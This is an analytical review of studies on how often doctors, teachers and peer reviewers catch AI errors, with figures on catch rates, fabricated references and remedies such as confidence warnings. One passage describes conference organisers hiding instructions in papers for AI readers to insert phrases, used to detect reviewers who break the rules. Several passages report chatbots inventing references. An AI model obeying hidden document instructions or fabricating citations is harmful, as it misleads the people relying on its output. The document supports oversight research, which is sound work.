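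In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) tested whether doctors respond differently to advice labelled as coming from an AI or from a human. They gave 265 doctors eight chest X-ray cases each, with a suggested diagnosis that was right in six cases and wrong in two. Human experts had prepared all of the advice, but each doctor was told, at random, that it came from either an AI or an experienced radiologist. Wrong advice lowered accuracy about equally under both labels. The 138 radiologists in the study rated the advice as poorer when they thought it came from an AI, but their diagnoses were no more accurate.

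Individual doctors differed a lot. Each saw two cases with wrong advice. About 28% of the radiologists got both cases wrong, and about 28% got both right. Among the 127 doctors from internal and emergency medicine, 42% got both wrong and 17% got both right. Some of this variation is luck because each doctor saw only two such cases, so a hospital couldn't use a test this short to identify the doctors who reliably catch wrong advice.

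Gaube and colleagues' result supports the objection, at least for X-rays. Much of what researchers call automation bias may be ordinary anchoring on someone else's answer. A follow-up using the same materials, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, complicates this explanation a little. All the advice in that study was correct, and doctors were more accurate when they thought it came from an AI.

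Still, the objection offers little reassurance about human oversight, because a doctor who follows wrong advice from anyone is a poor check on an AI. An AI system can also give the same wrong advice in hundreds of hospitals, while a colleague's mistake usually reaches only that colleague's patients. And doctors typically look at a case themselves before asking a colleague, as Gaube and colleagues note, whereas software can show them its answer before they have formed a view. If the objection is right, warning doctors to distrust machines won't help much, because the doctors who resisted wrong advice didn't do so out of distrust of the machine.

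### Why a doctor might follow a wrong answer

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why experts miss an AI's errors: the AI directs their attention, it saves them effort, they see it as an authority, and, if it is a language model, its writing is fluent. The evidence is stronger for some of these explanations than for others.

Some studies have tested the attention explanation directly. A mark on an image draws the eye, and an unmarked image may suggest there is nothing to find. In the British eye-tracking study, the AI's prompts changed where readers looked only when the prompts were incorrect. This fits the explanation, but the study had ten readers and used cases chosen to contain many errors. Another study, *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, had three readers, and its main analysis excluded false prompts.

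Agreeing with an answer takes less effort than working one out. In Kim and colleagues' study, readers spent 136 seconds on a scan with the AI and 179 seconds without it. But the specialists also read faster with the AI, and false alarms did not mislead them, so working faster does not necessarily mean working carelessly. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, cite experiments in which people relied more on AI when they had more variables to consider. The measure of complexity in those experiments suits simple tasks, such as planning a route, better than it suits medical records.

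If the machine's authority were the main cause, people who trust AI more should follow its errors more often. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most of the physicians gave those patients more doses and judged the drug more effective for them. The physicians' views of the AI's reliability and their attitudes to AI in general made no difference. Together with Gaube and colleagues' finding on labels, this is fairly good evidence that doctors can follow a machine's errors without any particular trust in AI.

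Legal concerns may also lead doctors to defer to AI. Two radiologists in Kim and colleagues' study said they would feel obliged to follow up the AI's findings even if they doubted them, because of the possible legal consequences. A doctor in this position would order the scan despite having noticed the error. Better training would not change that, but a hospital policy that protected doctors who disagreed with the AI for good reasons might.

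Sánchez found no study that had directly tested the effect of fluent language. The doctors in Qazi and colleagues' study read errors in fluent prose, but no one read the same errors in clumsy prose for comparison. A study could easily test this by giving one group a wrong diagnosis in confident paragraphs and another group the same diagnosis as a bare list.

Sánchez suggests that how much effort checking takes also matters. A radiologist can check a mark by looking at one spot, but checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Nobody has tested this either, but it would explain why the specialists dismissed false aneurysms easily while trained doctors did badly with flawed advice from ChatGPT.

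### Doctors who ignore good advice

Other studies have found doctors trusting AI too little. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, gave 372 Danish primary care physicians descriptions of patients who might have a urinary tract infection. The physicians made their decisions before and after seeing a diagnostic result, which was randomly either an AI prediction or a dipstick urine test. Both were equally accurate, but the physicians changed their beliefs 41% less in response to the AI.

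About a third of the physicians largely ignored the AI. Those who used it mistakenly treated positive and negative results as equally informative. For example, if a test detects 90% of infections but also comes out positive for 40% of healthy patients, a negative result cuts the odds of infection to a sixth, while a positive one raises them to only 2.25 times their previous value. A doctor who gives both results the same weight may prescribe antibiotics too readily. The physicians also counted information twice when the AI's result repeated what they already knew, as Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists did. Overall, the AI led to more antibiotic prescriptions.

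Since doctors have used dipsticks for years, the 41% may reflect familiarity more than dislike of AI. It also doesn't show that sceptical doctors are good at noticing an AI's errors, because someone who discounts all of its advice will discount the good advice too.

Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, measured both kinds of mistake in the same doctors. Twenty-two endoscopists watched videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer, and judged them with and without AI. Pathologists had confirmed the right answer for every case from tissue samples. The published counts give this picture of the decisions that the doctors made with AI:

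| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 715 | 165 |
| AI wrong | 55 | 99 |

The doctors' catch rate was therefore 36%. Their false override rate, the share of the AI's correct outputs that they changed to wrong ones, was 19%. The doctors were right in 74% of decisions and the AI in 85%, so they corrected too few of its errors and rejected too much of its good advice. In interviews, they often couldn't explain why they had rejected the AI's advice, except to say that it "did not feel right".

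Roser and colleagues suggest that blindly trusting the AI would have made about 16% more of the assessments correct. This figure counts the 165 wrong decisions that blind trust would have corrected but not the 55 right ones that it would have made wrong. The net gain would have been 110 decisions, or about 11%, which is still large.

The four expert endoscopists switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one about as often as the others did. In cases they had judged correctly without the AI and the AI got wrong, the experts switched 5 times out of 18 (28%) and the others 15 times out of 52 (29%). These numbers are small, but they give little reason to think that an expert's approval makes the AI's errors harmless.

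Other studies also show good AI advice going unused. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports that the second readers missed 45 cancers, 13 of which the AI had correctly flagged. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked on difficult written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Nobody measured why the doctors gained so little from GPT-4.

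Ziadeh and Knoche think much of the evidence for automation bias comes from people with little reason to try hard. They compared nine studies that found the bias with four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, for tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did the kind of task they do at work, studies found a much weaker bias or none.

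This is a useful warning against applying results from online workers to surgeons. But Ziadeh and Knoche sorted the studies afterwards, and the studies differed in other ways, such as whether people had to predict the future. Their breakdown of the nine studies also adds up to ten. The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment were rating mammograms, a normal part of a radiologist's work, and still followed most of the wrong suggestions. Doing their own kind of work probably reduces people's bias but doesn't remove it.

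### What experience and training protect against

Experience seems to protect doctors best against false alarms that they can inspect, in a specialty they know well. It only partly protected the radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study against wrong ratings, and the British screening readers missed many cancers that the AI had not flagged. A review of other experiments, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reports that experts and people with more confidence in themselves followed wrong advice less often. But confidence can also lead a doctor to reject good advice. A study of colonoscopy suggests that the protection that experience gives may not last if doctors stop practising without AI.

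Inexperienced people can still be better off with the AI. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted X-rays before and after seeing an AI's feedback. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 among students. When it was right, accuracy rose by about 13 points both overall and among students. If those effects stayed the same at other error rates, the AI could be wrong more than half the time before the students did worse with it. This calculation counts every mistake equally, although a missed fracture may matter more to a patient than other mistakes.

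The evidence on training is weaker. Qazi and colleagues showed that planted errors can still mislead doctors who have had twenty hours of training, but they did not show whether the training helps at all. The model in their trial is also well behind the best models of late 2026. Newer models make fewer mistakes, and the remaining mistakes may be harder to spot.

None of these experiments measured how often doctors catch an AI's errors in ordinary practice, where errors are rarer and patients' health depends on the answer. The closest evidence is MASAI, a Swedish trial that Sánchez describes. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to mammogram reading with AI support or standard reading by two radiologists. With AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0 and did 44% less reading. Cancers found between screenings were no more common than with standard reading. So the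 AI helped overall, but the trial did not report how often radiologists corrected it.

A trial similar to MASAI could test whether seeing the AI's output makes readers miss more of the cancers that the AI overlooks. Researchers would run the AI on every mammogram but hide its output from the readers in one group, with the same number of readers per mammogram in both groups. They would follow the women long enough for missed cancers to appear, identify the cancers that the AI had overlooked, and compare the share that readers in each group had found. If the true rates were 71% without AI and 39% with it, as in the eye-tracking study, about 34 such cancers per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the AI overlooked one cancer per 1,000 women, each group would need about 34,000 women, so the trial could be smaller than MASAI. Comparing experienced with inexperienced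 readers would take more women, though probably not more than a national programme screens in a year.

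## Do teachers and scientific reviewers notice?

Researchers have also planted errors to find out whether teachers notice when an AI gives a wrong mark.

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested whether 1,339 teachers in Greece would notice a wrong mark. Each teacher saw one student's exercise in their own subject, a list showing which of its five parts were right, and a mark of 5 out of 10, which the researchers attributed at random to either an AI grading system or a colleague. The 5 was always wrong. About half of the teachers saw work with four correct parts, which deserved an 8, and the rest saw work with only one, which deserved a 2. Each teacher then entered the mark they thought the work deserved.

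The table shows how far the teachers' marks were, on average, from the fair mark. A teacher who kept the 5 would be 3 points away, and one who fully corrected it would be 0 points away.

| | 5 came from "a colleague" | 5 came from "an AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Work deserved 8 (harsh error) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Work deserved 2 (lenient error) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

When the 5 was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they thought an AI had given it. Goulas and colleagues estimate the difference at 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50) after adjusting for subject, county and characteristics such as age and experience, and describe the gap as 22% larger under the AI label. When the 5 was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

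### What the 22% leaves out

Teachers who thought a colleague had given the harsh mark left 46% of the error in place, and the AI label raised this only to 53%. Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* presents the effect of the AI label as the main news, but nearly half of the error would remain even if teachers treated an AI's marks exactly like a colleague's.

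Anchoring probably explains much of what remained. The suggested 5 would explain why teachers gave weak work more than a 2 and good work less than an 8, whereas generosity would explain only the higher marks for weak work. The experiment cannot show how strong the anchoring was, because every teacher saw a suggested mark. Some teachers may avoid very high and very low marks even without a suggestion, which would produce similar results.

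The averages also don't give a catch rate. A gap of 1.38 could mean that nearly half the teachers left the 5 unchanged while the others gave an 8, or that almost everyone gave a 6 or a 7. The first case would include many reliable checkers and the second hardly any. Goulas and colleagues have deposited the individual marks, so anyone can check how they were distributed.

The 22% figure is slightly odd because it is the adjusted difference of 0.30 divided by the unadjusted gap of 1.38 under the human label. The unadjusted difference between the two averages is 0.20, or 14% of that gap. The adjustment is reasonable and may have removed some chance differences between the groups, but the confidence interval, which runs from about 8% to 36% of the gap, is more informative than either percentage.

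The human label also helps to test the objection by Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu that wrong advice from any source would have misled the doctors in the medical trials. The objection is mostly right for these teachers, since a mistake labelled as a colleague's did nearly as much damage as one labelled as an AI's. The AI label did increase the damage when the mark was harsh, whereas Gaube and colleagues found no such difference between AI and human labels among doctors reading X-rays.

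Teachers did not correct lenient marks well either. Goulas and colleagues write that teachers corrected lenient mistakes "equally well", but this compares the two labels with each other. Under both, teachers left more of the lenient error uncorrected than of the harsh one. The estimate of the label's effect is also much less precise for lenient marks. Its confidence interval, from −0.63 to 0.41, includes an effect as large as the one for harsh marks, although a combined analysis found that the label mattered more when the mark was harsh.

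It is unclear whether that contrast was preregistered. In *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations*, Goulas and Megalokonomou (2024) planned for 600 teachers in two groups, one for each label. The public part of the registry entry does not mention comparing harsh with lenient errors, but part of the entry is private, so the comparison may have been planned. If it was not, the researchers had two chances to find an effect and found it once, which is a reason to replicate the study.

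### Who deferred to the AI, and why

For harsh marks, the AI label had a clear effect among teachers under 51 (0.46 points), those with a postgraduate degree (0.44), humanities teachers (0.53) and those confident with technology (0.49). The effect was small and not significant among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, science and mathematics teachers, and those less confident with technology. Goulas and colleagues advise caution because the confidence intervals overlap for some of these comparisons, including the one by age.

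Megalokonomou is less cautious in Monash University's press release, where she suggests that the people promoting AI in schools "may be the least likely to catch its errors", but the subgroup results do not show this. They compare how each group treated an AI's mark with how it treated a colleague's, so a group can show a large difference because it is good at correcting colleagues. Younger teachers could have corrected more of the AI's error than older teachers did and still shown a larger difference, if they corrected even more of a colleague's error.

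The explanation for the label effect is the weakest part of the paper. After entering their mark, teachers rated the first grader's ability, intentions, fairness and responsibility, and whether they understood the reasoning behind the 5. From these ratings, Goulas and colleagues calculate that perceived ability accounts for about 73% of the effect on harsh marks and perceived responsibility for about 47%. These shares total more than 100%, so they must overlap. The timing is a more serious problem, because a teacher who has just let a 5 stand has a good reason to call the first grader competent.

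Teachers' ratings of the graders are also hard to reconcile with this account. If teachers leave marks alone because the grader seems able, the AI label could increase the error in this way only by making the grader seem more able. But teachers rated the human grader as more able, for both harsh and lenient marks. Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, that teachers also considered the AI less fair and less accountable, and that "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant". This fits the evidence from medicine, where physicians' opinions of an AI did not predict whether they followed its errors. Why the label had any effect remains unclear.

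### Marking without a checklist

Teachers in the experiment could work out the fair mark by counting, because there were five parts worth two points each. A history teacher marking thirty essays has no such list, so she may find it harder to be sure that a proposed mark is wrong, and she has more reason to accept it when she is tired. But she also has to read the essay to judge it at all, and may form her own opinion as she reads. Real marking could therefore go better or worse than the experiment.

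The teachers in the experiment also had little at stake. The survey took about seven minutes, the student was imaginary, and the researchers gave €0.50 to charity for each completed response. Ziadeh and Knoche's warning about people with little reason to try hard may apply to these teachers, even though they were experts doing a familiar task.

Every suggested mark in the experiment was wrong, so it could not measure the false override rate. Two further trials could measure much of what is missing. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025), in *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading*, planned to recruit about 1,500 teachers and compare marking with no suggestion, with an AI's mark, and with an AI's mark plus a short reason. Some of the AI's marks would be right and others wrong. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali (2026), in *Teacher Biases and AI*, planned to give 3,000 teachers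 a real handwritten script to mark without AI, with an ordinary chatbot, or with an assistant designed to be either fair or harsh. Neither registry entry reports results yet.

### Fabricated references

Most of the evidence from science concerns references that language models sometimes invent. Catching one takes no expertise, because searching for the title is usually enough to show that the paper does not exist. When an invented reference appears in a journal, the authors, reviewers and editors either did not look for the paper or looked and missed the problem.

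Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Their software failed to find some real papers, so they counted only the increase in failed searches above the rate from before language models. They estimate that the four archives they studied gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025.

They also followed 2,241 biology preprints with untraceable references through to publication, and found that 85% of the invented references were still in the published version. The 15% that disappeared is the best available estimate of how often peer review catches invented references, but it is rough. It may include references that authors removed without a reviewer's prompting, and it leaves out papers that journals rejected, perhaps partly because of their references.

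Prominent venues have the same problem. The detection company GPTZero scanned 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and found 100 invented references in 53 of them. Three to five expert reviewers had assessed each paper, according to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026). In *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe found invented references in nearly 300 papers from three series of language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half of these papers were from the most recent conference, EMNLP 2025.

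Estimates of the number of fabricated references depend heavily on the method. A team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University checked 97.1 million references in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers, and flagged 4,046 as fabricated in papers from January 2023 to February 2026 (counts from The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines*). Zhao and colleagues estimated about twice that number in the same archive for August 2025 alone. Topaz's team counted references it had individually judged fake, so it probably missed some. Zhao and colleagues counted everything above the old baseline, which could include other changes in what people cite or how they format it. Both found a steep rise, but the true number could be far from either estimate.

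Smaller audits show that detectors can flag real references and miss invented ones. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports that most suspicious references in computing education papers were ordinary mistakes or valid variants, although 2.3% of the papers at one 2026 conference contained an invented reference. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) re-examined 50 survey papers about AI and found 13 fabricated references in four of them. The first version of that audit had extracted no references from 16 of the papers, including three of the four with fabrications.

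None of this shows how often scientists check a reference and are fooled, because reviewers often don't check references at all. Topaz's team points out that about a quarter of references in medical journals contain some error, and takes this as evidence that verifying references is not a standard part of peer review (CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*). A published fake is therefore good evidence that nobody checked it, but much weaker evidence about whether a check would have caught it.

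In a few cases the authors have explained what they did. PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, retracted a commentary about the ageing brain in July 2026. Its authors had given Microsoft Copilot the database numbers of the papers they wanted to cite and asked it for formatted references. They admitted that they had not checked the result before submitting it. According to *谁的锅？* ("Who is to blame?") by 李 and 梅 (2026), most of the dozen or so references were to papers that nobody could find. Checking the references against the authors' original list of papers would have taken minutes.

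Topaz described a more worrying experience to 林 (2026) in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* ("Is AI creating a crisis in biomedical research?"). He studies AI and knew that chatbots invent references. After using a chatbot to polish a commentary, he checked every reference but missed a fake one that the chatbot had inserted. The journal's editor caught it. This is only an anecdote, but unlike the audits, it concerns a qualified person who did check.

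Not every fake reference comes from a careless scientist. Topaz told 林 that his audit measured how common the fakes were, not what caused them, and that paper mills, businesses that produce articles for sale, had contributed. People who buy these articles never intended to check them. Zhao and colleagues found that senior authors on papers with invented references had published 27% to 73% less before 2023 than those on comparable papers, depending on the archive. Inexperienced authors may be worse at recognising that a paper doesn't exist, as inexperienced radiologists were worse at resisting wrong advice, but they may also use AI more.

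### Reviews written with AI

Many peer reviewers now use AI too, though an AI-written review is not always a failure of human judgement. The best recent data come from ICML 2026, another large machine-learning conference. It banned language models for some reviewers and let others use them to understand papers and polish their writing, but not to judge the papers. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, surveyed reviewers afterwards, and 22.5% of those under the ban admitted using a model anyway. Detection software classified only about half of a sample of reviews under the ban as human-written, although such software often mistakes polished human writing for AI text.

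These figures show that reviewers used AI and broke rules, but not that anyone accepted a wrong criticism from an AI. The conference also moved 1,686 papers at random from the permissive rule to the ban, which barely changed their scores or chances of acceptance. But Kim and colleagues did not measure whether the reviews were accurate. They relied on ratings by area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee reviewers, and acknowledge that an AI-written review may look better without being more accurate.

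The conference's method of catching rule-breakers came closer to testing whether reviewers read what they submit. The organisers hid instructions in each paper for any language model reading it to include two phrases, drawn at random from about 170,000. Around 1.5% of the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban contained both phrases. Those reviewers had submitted a model's text and either hadn't noticed the planted phrases or didn't care about them. We can't calculate what share of reviewers notice such phrases, because nobody knows how many others spotted and deleted them. A phrase that fits the review is also much easier to overlook than a false claim about the paper.

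An AI-written review may even be better than a human one. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews with reviews by well-paid experts that editors and authors had considered unusually good. The AI reviews were better on every measure the researchers could construct. At the AAAI-26 conference, authors received an official AI review alongside the human ones, and survey respondents preferred the AI reviews on several criteria, including technical accuracy (*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026)). If a reviewer submits a good AI review unread, the author may get better advice than usual, but the AI is not being used as a tool, because no one has judged its criticisms.

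### The experiment that science lacks

Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which working scientists check AI output that contains known errors. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) comes close by varying whether people believe a human or an AI wrote an abstract, but this tests the effect of the label, not whether people catch mistakes. NeurIPS's 2026 experiment randomly assigns reviewers to work without AI, with a chatbot they can use freely, or with a chatbot and more structured guidance. Area chairs then assess the reviews without knowing which group each came from. The published plan does not mention planted errors, so the results may show which reviews area chairs prefer without showing whether reviewers noticed when the chatbot was wrong.

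The missing experiment needs a group without AI, because reviewers miss many flaws on their own. If reviewers with an AI did equally badly, the AI would not be the cause. Kim and colleagues cite a test at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that researchers had inserted into a paper.

Suitable papers already exist. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and published both the papers and the answers. The best AI system found 71 of the errors, the worst found 30, and all the systems together found 93. In all seven cases that no system found, Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. He tested only AI systems and did not measure how many false objections they raised.

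Researchers could give these papers to three groups of psychologists. One group would review them without help. A second would also receive an AI's report that identified some of the planted errors, missed others and contained a few mistaken objections. The third would receive the same report but believe that a senior colleague had written it. All three groups would earn more for accurate reviews.

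Comparing the groups would show whether the report made psychologists overlook errors it didn't mention, and whether it mattered who they thought had written the report. The researchers could also use the psychologists' responses to the report's objections to calculate a catch rate and a false override rate.

The experiment would need only about sixty psychologists per group if each faced five errors that the report misses, and if those working alone found half of these errors while those who had read the report found 35%. That would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, even if some reviewers were consistently better than others (a correlation of 0.2 between one person's answers). A pilot study would first have to identify errors that people find about half the time, since many may be as hard to spot as the flaw that 78 of the 79 reviews missed.

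A laboratory that uses AI agents would learn more from a version in which scientists receive a dataset and an AI's analysis of it. They could then check the analysis by rerunning it, which a reviewer with only the finished paper usually can't do.

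## Can human checking be made to work?

A checker who corrects only half of an AI's errors may still be worth having. But checkers also change some of the AI's correct answers to wrong ones. Review makes the results more accurate only if checkers fix more answers than they spoil, which depends partly on how often the AI is wrong.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose an AI is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and a person reviews every case with a catch rate of *c* and a false override rate of *f*. The errors that remain are the ones the person missed and the new ones the person introduced:

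final error rate = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Without review the error rate would be *e*, so review helps only if *c* × *e* is greater than *f* × (1 − *e*).

The table applies this to 1,000 exam scripts marked by an AI and reviewed by teachers who wrongly change 3% of the correct marks.

| AI's error rate | Teachers' catch rate | Errors without review | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 100 | 100 |
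| 10% | 40% | 100 | 87 |
| 1% | 40% | 10 | 36 |
| 1% | 100% | 10 | 30 |

This example assumes that teachers check 1,000 AI-marked scripts and wrongly change about 3% of the correct marks. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, the teachers have to catch more than 27% of its errors to reduce the total. If they catch 40%, 87 errors remain instead of 100, which is a small improvement for reading all the scripts. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, even teachers who catch all 10 of its errors leave about 30, because they introduce that many themselves.

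Real checkers can be much worse than 3%. The endoscopists in Roser and colleagues' study caught 36% of the AI's errors and wrongly overrode 19% of its correct answers. At those rates, review would help only if the AI was wrong more than about a third of the time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as their hospitals introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. At first they rejected 30% of the clots it flagged, but by the second year they rejected only 12%. When they diagnosed a clot that the AI had not found, 54% of the follow-up scans within 30 days showed no clot, according to both the radiologist and the AI. Treatment may have dissolved some of these clots, so some of the overrides may have been correct.

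The formula assumes that a checker who catches an error then gives the right answer. This is always true when there are only two possible answers, as in the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), but often false otherwise. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave 36 Estonian school students maths puzzles with ChatGPT's answers. The students rejected 69 of 144 wrong answers (48%) but then found the right answer only 22 times, so their catch rate was 15%. Similarly, a teacher can notice that a mark is too low and still not raise it enough.

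### Why better AI makes routine review harder to justify

As an AI improves, a reviewer has fewer errors to find and more correct answers they could wrongly change. Reviewers also tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes experiments that varied how often targets appeared among the items people checked. People missed a larger share of targets when targets were rarer, and in one experiment they missed over half when only 10% of the items contained one. Combining several people's answers usually reduces such errors, but here it increased the misses, because a majority vote gives the wrong answer when most of the voters are wrong.

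People also raised fewer false alarms when targets were rare. Teachers checking a very accurate AI might therefore wrongly change fewer than 3% of its correct marks, and the last two rows of the table may be too pessimistic. But even perfect teachers could remove only 10 errors, and they would have to read a hundred scripts for each one. That would be hard to justify on accuracy alone, though a school might still want teachers to read every script so that someone can explain each mark to the student.

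Reviewers may also have more to review. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of a review agency whose AI halves its error rate while AI-assisted development triples the number of applications. The agency then approves 50% more harmful applications than before.

Targeted review avoids much of this problem by sending people only the cases where the AI is likely to be wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the researchers sent people 122 test items on which the AI had low confidence, and the AI was wrong on 76 of them. At that error rate, a reviewer who wrongly overrides 3% of the AI's correct answers would need to catch only about 2% of its errors to improve the results.

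Suppose the AI that makes 10 errors in 1,000 scripts flags 50 scripts as doubtful, and 6 of the errors are among them. If teachers read only this twentieth of the scripts, catching 80% of the errors and spoiling 3% of the correct marks, the total would fall from 10 errors to between 6 and 7. The 4 errors in the unflagged scripts would remain.

How much this helps depends on how well the system's confidence matches its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases but 29.6% of the other's. A school choosing a marking system should therefore ask both how often it is right and how well its confidence scores identify marks that may be wrong.

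Targeted review has a drawback for those who want AI to remain a tool, because the other 950 marks take effect without anyone judging them.

### Warning signals

If the AI's output shows how doubtful it is, a checker can concentrate on the cases that need checking. Qazi and colleagues tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (June 2026). Seventy-two doctors, all with training in AI, diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendation for each. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the recommendations.

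Half of the doctors were assigned to see only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on medical benchmarks, and a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. Three language models each gave the recommendation a confidence rating, and the average determined the colour of the light. According to the trial's registry entry, red meant that the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green meant that all three models gave the highest possible confidence rating, and orange covered everything in between.

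Doctors who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In Qazi and colleagues' first trial, wrong advice had lowered trained doctors' scores by 14 points, so the warnings may have recovered about half of that loss, if the two trials are comparable. The confidence interval is wide, and the true benefit could be trivial or could offset nearly the whole loss. The score covers all six cases, so it doesn't show how much correct advice the doctors rejected. The plan gave both groups about 75 minutes, so the warnings probably did not take much extra time.

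This remedy relies on more AI. The three rating models were GPT-5.1 itself, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They rated errors that researchers had planted, which may be easier to recognise than errors GPT-5.1 would make on its own. If all three models make the same mistake about a disease, the doctor will see a green light beside a wrong diagnosis and may check it less carefully than with no light. A trial using errors ChatGPT makes on its own would show how often this happens.

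Someone also has to check the lights. *Flow-by-Flow* argues that if people delegate verification to an AI, somebody must verify that AI's work too, and the chain of checks has to end with a person whose time is limited. A hospital could keep this manageable by regularly testing the lights on cases with known answers, which takes far less time than checking every light.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

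A teacher who writes down a mark before seeing the AI's can't anchor on it. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, a rule or design that makes people think before they can accept an answer. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that, in one-off decisions, such methods have reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have. But it cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing methods did not reduce bias in judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

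The best recent trial with professionals found no advantage in having them make their own judgment before seeing the AI's. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 American doctors diagnose written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%. Those who made their own diagnosis first scored 75% alone and 82% after seeing the AI's analysis. The difference between 85% and 82% was not significant, and the trial was too small to detect a difference of less than about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher.

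Cases took 57 seconds longer when doctors judged first, which was not a significant difference. The difference was 92 seconds once the researchers excluded six doctors who had not followed the instructions. The doctors' answers also influenced the AI. In a sample of cases where the doctor went first, all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A hospital could prevent this by having the AI write its analysis before it receives the doctor's.

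Everett and colleagues did not plant errors in the AI's answers, so their trial shows which order gave better diagnoses with a fairly accurate AI, but not which order helps doctors catch its mistakes. Doctors could still be better protected from a wrong answer if they judge the case before seeing it.

Someone who judges before seeing the AI's answer can also abandon a good answer afterwards. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), five specialists who diagnosed cases and then saw the AI's evidence ended up agreeing strongly with the AI. Six other doctors who used the AI throughout agreed with it less. This is weak evidence because the groups were tiny and included different kinds of doctor, but it is a reason to record the first answer. For example, if a teacher's original mark and the AI's differ by more than two points, a colleague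 who has seen neither mark could read the essay.

This is ordinary double marking with an AI as one of the markers. The teacher still has to read and mark every essay, so it saves none of the time schools hope to save. People may also resist it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that in earlier research, people often found the methods that reduced over-reliance to be the most frustrating and cumbersome.

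### Explanations

An explanation helps a checker if it makes the answer easier to check than to work out. A highlighted route through a maze does this, because anyone can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking took less effort than doing the task.

Many explanations do not meet this condition. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes a 2023 study in which advice from a deliberately biased AI lowered clinicians' accuracy by about 11 percentage points. When the AI also gave explanations, the loss was still about 9 points.

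The most encouraging result with professionals comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues. They gave 101 American radiologists twenty cases each, with either no AI or one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

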